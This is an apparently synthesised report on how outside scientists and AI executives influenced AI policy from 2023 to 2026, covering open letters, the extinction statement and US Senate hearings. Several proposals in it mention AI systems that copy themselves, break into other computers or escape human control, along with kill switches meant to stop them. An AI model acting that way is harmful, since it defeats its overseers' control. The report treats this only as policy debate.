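# The influence of scientists and experts outside AI companies on AI policy, 2023 to 2026

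## Who counts as an outside expert, and what counts as influence

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in North America, Europe and Asia began to write rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models. Their executives often talk to ministers and legislators, and so do scientists who don't train such models, including university professors, nonprofit researchers and specialists who test AI systems. Some of these scientists warn of catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death, an irreversible loss of human control or human extinction. Others think those fears are exaggerated. This report is about whether governments listen to any of these scientists.

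More hangs on this than the scientists' own standing, because a well-known case for founding an AI company rests on a pessimistic answer.

### The seat-at-the-table argument

People who fear AI and build it anyway have to explain why. A common explanation, the seat-at-the-table argument, runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. Nobody can study the dangers of frontier models properly, or prove them to others, without training such models.
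3. A careful company near the front can pull its rivals towards better practice.
4. Governments give more weight to people who build the technology than to people who only comment on it.

Thus people who worry about AI should build frontier models.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's position a "calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document the company uses to shape the character of its Claude models. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". This argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, and each new company that acts on that premise makes it slightly more likely to be true.

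The older claim, about knowledge, appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods do not work on small models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it argued, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it, and it expected that to be possible only with large models. In a footnote, it added that access through an API, the interface by which customers send requests to a model, is too limited for work on a model's internals or its training.

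In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". His proposal weakens the claim that people worried about AI must build frontier models to study them, since with such access they could study models built by others. Companies would still decide which outsiders get access, unless a law decided it.

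Amodei (2026) gives the fullest account of influence on rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published two months later. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is one executive's recollection, and he does not say which practices he has in mind, so it is hard to know how far to rely on it. He says the leading company has more of this influence, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

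The claim about governments has the least written support. Askell and colleagues say that commercial success gives Anthropic a greater impact on "policy issues and industry norms". In its Charter, OpenAI gave a similar reason for staying at the cutting edge: "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic claims on its *Policy* page to have a "front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise, and also says there that the industry alone should not govern it. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists advocacy to policymakers as a priority, alongside security and alignment.

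No developer says in these passages that governments ignore everyone else, though people informally make the blunter claim that regulators take the opinions of big companies seriously and those of academics and activists much less so. The claim that a person must build frontier models to be heard is different from the claim that governments listen more readily to those who build them. One clear case of an outsider changing a law would disprove the first. The second could be true even if outsiders had changed many laws, so testing it requires comparing how readily governments listen to each group. Even if it is true, that alone wouldn't show that the extra attention is worth the extra acceleration.

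There is a case for listening to AI builders about danger in particular, because a warning is more credible from someone with a reason not to raise a false alarm. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht thinks that a frontier company willing to blow the whistle could be decisive, especially if the most capable models never leave the company. He worries that Anthropic also pursues political goals, and that the two roles interfere with each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more skeptical. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Amodei called for slower progress as the head of Anthropic, which, on Karpf's reading, was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf asks whether such an industry should police itself at all.

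### Where the line runs

"Outside expert" here means a researcher or specialist who, at the time in question, holds no job or executive role at a company that develops frontier models. This definition is crude, and several of the best-known people in the field are hard to classify under it.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, is fairly easy to classify. He was an insider until he resigned from Google in the spring of 2023. What he has told governments since then counts as outside expertise, even if he learned some of it at Google.

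Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is harder to classify. He counts as outside because LawZero, the donor-funded nonprofit he founded, does not train frontier models, although one could argue that its own technical research on safer AI systems puts him in the same line of work as the companies. If LawZero began training frontier models, he would no longer count as outside, even if it remained a nonprofit. OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, and the seat-at-the-table argument applies to any organization that builds these models, whatever its legal form.

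A professor who owns a start-up is an insider if the start-up trains frontier models, even when she is teaching. If it sells hospital software that runs on other people's models, she is an outsider with a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or career stake that could bias her advice, whether or not it does.

Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens humanity, has been both an insider and an outsider. He was an insider as chief AI scientist at Meta, although he also held a university chair and argued as a scientist would. Since leaving to found his own company, he has been an outsider, provided that company does not develop frontier models, but he has a commercial interest in the technical approach he favours. His years at Meta do not count as independent science, even though he openly disagreed with other developers, but Meta's paying him is no reason to dismiss his arguments from that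 time entirely. As with Hinton, his employment determines only whether he is classed as an insider or an outsider, not whether he was right.

Independent evaluators, organisations outside the developers that test their models or investigate their incidents, are the hardest case for this definition. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, names one of them, METR, as an example of the kind of team he wants inside every frontier company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he offered evaluators a desk in Anthropic's offices, an entry badge, company computers, direct access to staff and permissions comparable to those of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company may remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

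Somebody who works under those terms looks much like an employee. They still count as outsiders because they hold no job at the company, and their freedom to publish bad news matters more than a job title anyway. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place among a bank's staff, which makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is. A bank cannot send its supervisor home, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Amodei asks governments to require the same of the other companies. Until they do, an evaluator depends on the developer for the terms that make its advice valuable.

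Academia has industry ties too. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants the largest academic AI conference to work out where scientists agree on policy questions. He concedes that many of its attendees come from industry, that its leaders have industry ties and that it depends heavily on industry money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those reviewers already follow can manage this, and perhaps they can. Still, these ties mean that "outside" describes a person's employer, and who funds that person has to be checked separately in each case.

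### From the meeting room to the statute book

An expert has reach if policymakers invite her, meet her, take her testimony, appoint her or cite her, but she has influence only if she leads a government to say, write or do something it otherwise would not have. People often offer reach as proof of influence because it is easy to count.

A citation in an official document is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind. Alexander Love examined 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, he found no accompanying change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments to US agencies on AI, reports his explanation that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. They often cite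 comments they then reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

An expert's effect can stop at any of four levels. The lowest is *access*, which means getting to meet policymakers. Money helps with this, and few professors have as much access as Anthropic's lobbyists. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

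The next form of influence is over the *agenda*, meaning what the people in the room talk about. Bommasani gives an example from the series of international AI summits that Britain began in 2023. At the first, Vice President Kamala Harris said that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, opened with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Scientists had helped to set the earlier agenda, and it changed because the American government had changed, not because the science had reversed in those fifteen months.

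The third level, *text*, covers whose words or proposals entered a document, such as a bill, a code of practice or a joint statement. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US government and leading developers signed in September 2026, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed that month. This appears to be an executive's idea in a government text. But the accord is voluntary, so it does not reach the last level, *outcome*, which covers what became binding or received public money.

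Success at one level does not ensure success at the next. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, during the same quarter in which the company's lobbyists had repeatedly visited the department. Anthropic's models became unavailable, and it had to negotiate urgently. Some of the meetings may have been part of those negotiations, and without them the controls might have been worse or lasted longer. But anyone who had measured Anthropic's influence by its meetings that spring would have been badly wrong about the outcome.

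### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a professor of computer security and the chief executive of an AI company both tell a parliamentary committee that companies should have to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. A year later a law passes with that deadline, and both of them mention it in their biographies.

The public record, which consists of two testimonies and a statute, fits three different explanations. The professor may have drafted the clause, and the executive may have endorsed it once he saw that it would pass. The committee may have ignored her for years and acted only when the executive's support showed that industry would not fight the clause. Or a bad incident the previous spring may have settled the matter before either of them spoke.

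If the professor or the executive alone would have been enough to get the law passed, it would have passed without the other. Under a strict reading of the definition, neither of them then had any influence, which seems wrong. It is more accurate to say that they had influence together, and that the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

Political scientists know this problem from the study of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. The same caution applies to scientists, who are no less inclined than companies to claim credit for a law they agree with. Analyzing large bodies of text has done little to settle who had influence. According to Tran and colleagues, computational studies of public comments find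 at best weak associations between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain.

Some evidence helps narrow down who influenced a policy. Dates can show who asked for a measure first, and successive drafts can show when a phrase was added and whose submission it came from. Officials sometimes explain afterwards what persuaded them, although they have reasons to prefer a flattering version. The most useful cases are those in which outside experts and developers wanted opposite things, because the result cannot match both. When the two groups agree, the result gives almost no indication of whom officials listened to.

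### Advocates and brokers

Experts also differ in how they try to affect a policymaker's choices. Roger Pielke Jr., a science-policy scholar, drew the distinction in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, and Tran and colleagues apply it to AI. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and presents evidence that narrows the options. An honest broker widens the options by presenting evidence from different views and from emerging science. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions without trying to influence the choice.

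The word "honest" in "honest broker" is unfortunate because it implies that advocates are dishonest. A scientist who asks a legislature to ban a certain kind of model, believing it could kill millions, is an advocate and may be entirely honest. Both developers and outsiders can be issue advocates. Amodei was one when he set out five principles for AI legislation in November 2026, and so is a professor who campaigns for a treaty. The same person can also be both an advocate and an honest broker. Bengio has signed public warnings and has also led an international report whose main purpose, as Bommasani describes it, is to synthesise evidence.

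An advocate's influence tends to be easier to find in legal texts than a broker's. An advocate asks for something specific, such as a reporting deadline or a ban, and a reader can later look for it in the statute. A broker who persuades a minister that she has five options instead of two may change a great deal, even though none of his wording appears in the law.

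## The public warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, outside experts tried to get governments to react with an open letter, a resignation and a one-sentence statement.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after GPT-4 was released. The institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree to pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. OpenAI had recently written that independent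 review before training might become important "at some point", and the institute replied that this point had come.

The letter also listed slower measures, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute later asked for licences that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe. Governments could adopt any of these measures without stopping training runs, so the letter could influence policy even if its main demand failed.

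The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the open letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at the end of March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, so not all the signatories were disinterested. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, but that total is weak evidence of expert opinion because anyone could sign and someone had maliciously added false names to the early list. The institute's count of more than 1,500 professors is more relevant.

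No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but it had not been training the model before the letter either. Six months after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in a press release (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that companies acknowledged massive risks but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. The institute conceded that a pause "never materialized" and thought that the race had intensified.

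Governments did not impose a moratorium either. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that when a journalist asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter, she did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI. Within days, President Biden discussed AI with his science and technology advisers (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). Only timing connects that meeting to the letter, and the White House rarely arranges such meetings in less than a week.

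The letter's influence is much easier to see in Brussels, where the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. On 17 April, twelve members working on the Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Two of them, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were leading Parliament's work on the Act. The members referred to the pause letter by its organiser's name, rejected its "more alarmist statements" and accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules written specifically for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and asked Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit. According to Fox News, Tudorache told reporters that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily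 alarmist" but took it as a signal to act.

This is good evidence that the letter reached the people drafting a law, but weaker evidence that it influenced them. The twelve first gave another reason, that the public release of powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the past year had "prompted us to pause and reflect". ChatGPT might have led them to make the same promise without the letter. The parliamentarians also left out the institute's demand that developers stop, which would have burdened developers most, and asked them instead for "an ever-increasing sense of responsibility".

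### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton resigned from Google without a petition behind him, saying he wanted to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. His reason bears on the seat-at-the-table argument, because he already had a seat and evidently thought it limited what he could say. But freedom to speak is useful only if others want to listen, and Hinton had shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A junior researcher who did the same would probably have lost the job without gaining an audience.

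Hinton's resignation came with no proposal for governments to adopt or refuse, so its effect on policy is hard to isolate. It had a clearer effect on the next warning. Before the end of the month, he was among the first people shown a new statement, and the organisers led their press release with his name.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published that statement on 30 May. It was a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had suggested a sentence in place of a longer letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the organisers did not want to push a menu of 30 interventions because that "dilutes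 the message". As a result, the statement contained no request to governments that anybody could later check.

More than 350 people signed the statement at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell, professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and three chief executives: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. No leader of Meta, including LeCun, had signed. According to Roose, the statement went to a few prominent experts before it went to the companies. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for executives who had voiced such fears only in private.

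The center put "Top AI Scientists Warn" in the headline of its release. The headline of Roose's New York Times article credited "Industry Leaders", and DW's headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), also left out the scientists. Scientists had organised the warning, but anybody who read only the two news headlines would have thought it came from the companies.

### From the statement to the speeches

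On 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the one-sentence statement in full to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, presenting it as a warning from "leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a global body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. The body would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts.

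The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online soon after its release and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". He quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). In the same speech, he announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test new models, and said that at the Bletchley Park summit the following week he would propose an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

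Von der Leyen and Sunak each read out the statement's one sentence in a speech that also proposed the same kind of panel. This is about as direct as public evidence of influence on the agenda gets. It does not show that the statement produced the panel or the institute, since the statement mentions neither. Von der Leyen had committed herself to AI legislation years before, and Sunak's government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Either of them may have settled on a policy first and looked for a quotation afterwards. According to Roose, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international organisation like the one that oversees nuclear energy a week before the statement. Neither leader took up that proposal in these speeches, so the executives did not simply get the design they preferred.

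Britain's taskforce was also connected to the pause letter through its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed it. Nothing in the public record shows that signing it got him the job, and Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

The White House's response to the statement was vaguer. The day after its release, a reporter asked John Kirby, spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and John Kirby 5/31/23 Transcript* (2023), Kirby said that the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since entering office. He cited a recent White House meeting with the chief executives of technology companies as an example and did not mention any scientists.

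The next day, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets about a meeting in the Oval Office with "eight leading scientists" in AI, some of whom feared that it could overtake human thinking, as the Washington Examiner (2023) reported. He was describing a private meeting, and only the timing links his remark to the statement. The remark does show that scientists had reached the president and that he remembered what worried them. He did not name the eight, so it is unclear how many worked outside AI companies.

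Timing is also the only link between the public warnings and a meeting that Biden held with AI experts and researchers in San Francisco on 20 June. In his opening remarks, Biden said that he had discussed AI with his science advisers earlier in the year, before he convened company chiefs in May (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*).

### Whose signatures counted?

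Governments took up the statement's language more than the pause letter's. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it alongside outside scientists, so it is unclear from the speeches whose signatures mattered. The clearest evidence comes from Sunak, who credited the sentence to "the world's leading AI experts" but said leaders had to act because so many of "the biggest developers of this technology themselves" had warned of the risks. His explanation suggests that the executives' signatures had more influence.

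Outsiders wrote the sentence, gathered the first signatures and took it to the companies. If Hendrycks was right that some executives had spoken only in private until then, the outsiders may have influenced governments by getting executives to speak publicly. That seems plausible for some executives, but less so for Altman, who had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that month that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

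The pause letter is a better test of outsiders' influence, because outsiders and developers wanted different things. Few people at the leading companies signed it, according to Roose. The companies kept training, and no government stopped them. The developers got their way, but the comparison with the statement is imperfect. The letter asked governments to halt part of an industry within months, while the statement required no action from those who agreed with it. The statement was also a single sentence, which is much easier to put in a speech than the letter's page of demands. A moratorium might have failed even if every chief executive had supported it.

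### Publicity, capture and distraction

Much of the criticism concerned the executives. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) described the signatories as a who's who of corporate leaders developing the technology they were warning about. Some critics thought companies would profit from the impression that their products were powerful enough to end the world. Others suspected regulatory capture. Altman supported government licences for the largest models, and a company that can afford a licence might welcome a rule that keeps out competitors who can't.

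These suspicions are reasonable, but they explain the executives' motives better than the scientists'. The Future of Life Institute also wanted licences, though it had no model to sell. Hendrycks's account of private fears suggests a different motive for the executives, although he had an interest in presenting his signatories as sincere. Meta's absence fits either view. Its leaders may have doubted the danger, or they may have seen that licensing would suit Meta less than OpenAI, because Meta let outsiders download its models.

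Critics had also accused the pause letter of hype. The institute replied in its FAQs that AI was already competitive with people at a wide range of tasks and that several companies openly aimed to match humans at almost any task. It added that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI, raised a different objection. She and others thought the letter amplified a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" at the expense of problems people already had. The first source the institute cited for the letter's claims about risk was a paper Gebru had co-written about the dangers of large language models. She agreed that AI posed dangers but objected to the ones the institute chose to emphasize. She later also objected to warnings of extinction from people who had "poured billions of dollars" into AI companies.

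The organisers replied that governments could do both. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among the harms that concerned it, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks said that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". Sunak's speech partly supports this reply. He listed weapons, disinformation, fraud and child abuse before loss of control, told people not to lose sleep over loss of control, and asked his government's new institute to study social harms such as bias as well. But Gebru's objection is about where attention and money go over many years, so one speech can't settle it.

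### Two more letters in 2025

Outside experts kept using open letters after the mood in Washington changed. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for AI "red lines" in a speech at the United Nations, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. Three nonprofits had prepared it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 scientists and politicians signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio and two former heads of state, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. They wanted an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They suggested bans, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or copies itself without permission, but left the choice to governments.

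Days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His objection was broader than the letter's proposal, but it would cover the kind of enforceable agreement the signatories wanted.

By then Hinton had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield, who had signed the pause letter. Any official recognises a Nobel, and ten laureates had signed the red-lines call. It is harder to credit the prize with Hinton's access to government, because the year before he won it, von der Leyen and Sunak had already quoted a statement he helped to launch. The ten laureates' signatures did not prevent a flat refusal from the United States.

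In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement with a stricter demand than its pause letter. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They wanted the ban to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures early on, and the total later passed 134,000, over four times as many as the pause letter collected. Neither the US government nor the European Union has imposed the prohibition.

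## Congress in 2023 and 2024: hearings and closed forums

Two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, two US senators began asking AI experts and executives at public hearings what Congress should do. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Blumenthal opened the first by saying that the series was meant to "write the rules of AI". The transcripts record what each witness asked for, so readers can compare those requests with the plan the two senators published after the second hearing.

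### Who testified

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, in which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. She concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", though this depends on who is counted as industry.

In her appendix, Leach labels eight witnesses only as technology industry. They are Altman, Amodei, executives from IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the heads of three small companies that make or detect synthetic media. Three more have a mixed label: Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google. Leach labels Helen Toner and William Saunders as formerly industry because Toner had sat on OpenAI's board and Saunders had worked there.

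| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with only an industry label | 8 | 38% |
| Also those with a mixed label | 11 | 52% |
| Also those who had left the industry | 13 | 62% |

Leach's text gives another figure, "ten of sixteen participants", which does not match the 21 names in her appendix. Adding Bengio and Marcus to the first group but leaving out Mitchell gives ten.

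Bengio's label is the most debatable. He testified as a professor and the head of Mila, a research institute with public funding. He had co-founded an AI start-up, but in 2023 he did not work for a frontier developer. Judged by their employers at the time, nine witnesses were researchers or specialists from outside such companies, including professors of law and journalism. Only Altman and Amodei ran companies whose main business was training frontier models, though Microsoft and Nvidia had large financial stakes in such models.

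Some witnesses were invited because of a previous job. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists the witnesses at the last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", as Toner, Mitchell, Saunders and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. None of them was still an insider at a frontier developer, but the senators wanted to hear what they had seen there. This lends some support to a modest version of the seat-at-the-table argument, since their time as insiders helped them get invited to testify. It also suggests that people can leave these companies and still be heard in Congress.

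Leach focuses more on what the witnesses said than on how many there were. She finds that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead so that American values prevail. She says the senators adopted these beliefs from industry. Her evidence consists of representative quotations, and the order of events does not always fit her account. She cites Senator Dick Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential, but he said this in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, though he might have picked up the idea from companies earlier. One of the largest claims about benefits came from someone outside the industry, Stuart Russell, who put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

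Leach has a better case on inevitability. In July 2023, Blumenthal brought up the experts who wanted to pause AI development, said "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses at the hearing, Bengio and Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal took their warnings very seriously but still dismissed a pause, the one request that would have stopped the companies.

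### Altman and Marcus

Altman and Marcus testified together on 16 May 2023, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded AI companies but was best known for criticising systems like ChatGPT as unreliable. He thought human-level AI might be 50 years away. He worried about persuasive lies, bad medical advice and companies whose plan, he said, amounted to "Trust us".

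The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains an unusually clean comparison, because Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus wanted:

1. a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines;
2. an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them;
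3. public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

Altman wanted:

1. an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away;
2. safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself;
3. independent audits.

The two lists are similar but differ on which models the rules would cover. Marcus wanted somebody to examine any product before it reached 100 million people, which would have included ChatGPT. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for later systems, closer to human-level intelligence, so ChatGPT could have stayed on the market without a licence. Marcus also wanted companies to reveal what data they trained on and independent scientists to examine models before release.

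Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. This openly baffled Senator Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence. Altman and Marcus had both agreed with him that an agency should oversee AI.

The senators treated Marcus, the professor, and Altman, the chief executive, somewhat differently. Durbin called the hearing historic because large corporations had come to "plead with us to regulate them". Marcus wanted much the same thing, but a call for regulation is less remarkable from a critic of the industry. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone else was qualified, he offered to send recommendations. The exchange was partly a joke, but Kennedy was asking the head of a company who might regulate it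 while Marcus, an independent scientist, sat a few feet away.

At the hearing, Marcus prompted what became one of the best-known warnings by an AI executive. When Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal turned back to Altman, who said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and then gave his "quite wrong" warning. Bengio cited that warning to the same subcommittee in July.

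### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The second hearing took place on 25 July. Axios (2023) previewed it as an appearance by Anthropic's chief executive "and two professors". Blumenthal called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in Congress.

Amodei presented evidence that the professors did not have, from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help people misuse biology. He reported that current models could already supply some of the specialised knowledge for making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably, and that they might supply all of it within two or three years. This fits the claim that developers can produce evidence others can't. Blumenthal was impressed enough to return to the study at the end of the hearing, when he asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. However, Anthropic was describing its own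 unreleased research, so senators had little means of checking it.

Amodei wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models themselves, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests, including third-party tests, before release, and more money for the science of testing, for instance through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one enforced the tests, as long as it happened quickly.

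Bengio asked for licences, independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He went well beyond Amodei on funding and wanted the world to invest at least as much in safety as in making AI more capable. He also wanted several secure laboratories, overseen by more than one country, to work on defences against AI that had escaped human control. He did not think companies should run these laboratories, because the aim of making money would get mixed up with protecting people. He also suggested that governments stop more large models from being released for anyone to download.

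Russell endorsed licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international body. His specialty was the problem of control, which Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, put as how to "maintain power, forever" over more powerful entities. He added four proposals of his own:

- People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
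- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being.
- A kill switch should operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
- The government should remove systems from the market if they break the rules, even if the developer says that compliance is too hard.

Of these ideas, recalls would have cost developers the most. Russell argued that a company that could go out of business over a recall would have a strong reason to find out how its systems worked. When Blumenthal asked him, Amodei agreed that there should be a way to recall a system that had passed its tests but proved unsafe.

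Being an executive also exposed Amodei to questions about commercial interests that Hawley did not ask the professors. Hawley spent much of his first round asking about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million, and about what Google might do with the technology. Bengio told Senator Amy Klobuchar that many academics had no commercial ties and had a reputation to protect, which made them "not perfect" but a good yardstick.

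### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists the framework's five parts as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), developers of sophisticated models or models used in high-risk situations would have to register with the oversight body.

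| Request | Altman or Amodei | Marcus, Bengio or Russell | In the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Altman | All three | Yes |
| A new regulator | Altman; Amodei had no preference | Marcus, Russell | Yes |
| Independent tests or audits | Both | All three | Yes, audits by the regulator |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | Altman | Russell | Yes |
| A way to shut systems down | Amodei, when asked | Russell | Yes, as "safety brakes" |
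| Limits on technology reaching adversaries | Amodei | None | Yes |
| Recall of unsafe systems | Amodei, when asked | Marcus, Russell | No |
| Public money for safety research | Amodei, for testing | Marcus, Bengio | No |
| An international body or standard | Altman | All three | No |

Executives and outsiders agreed on most of these points, including licensing. Altman proposed it in his opening statement in May, Graham took it up and Marcus agreed. CSET connects the idea with its own executive director, who told a House committee in June that a new agency might have to license AI software. By July, Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. He said this before Amodei, Bengio and Russell spoke, but he had already read their testimony, so they could still have influenced him.

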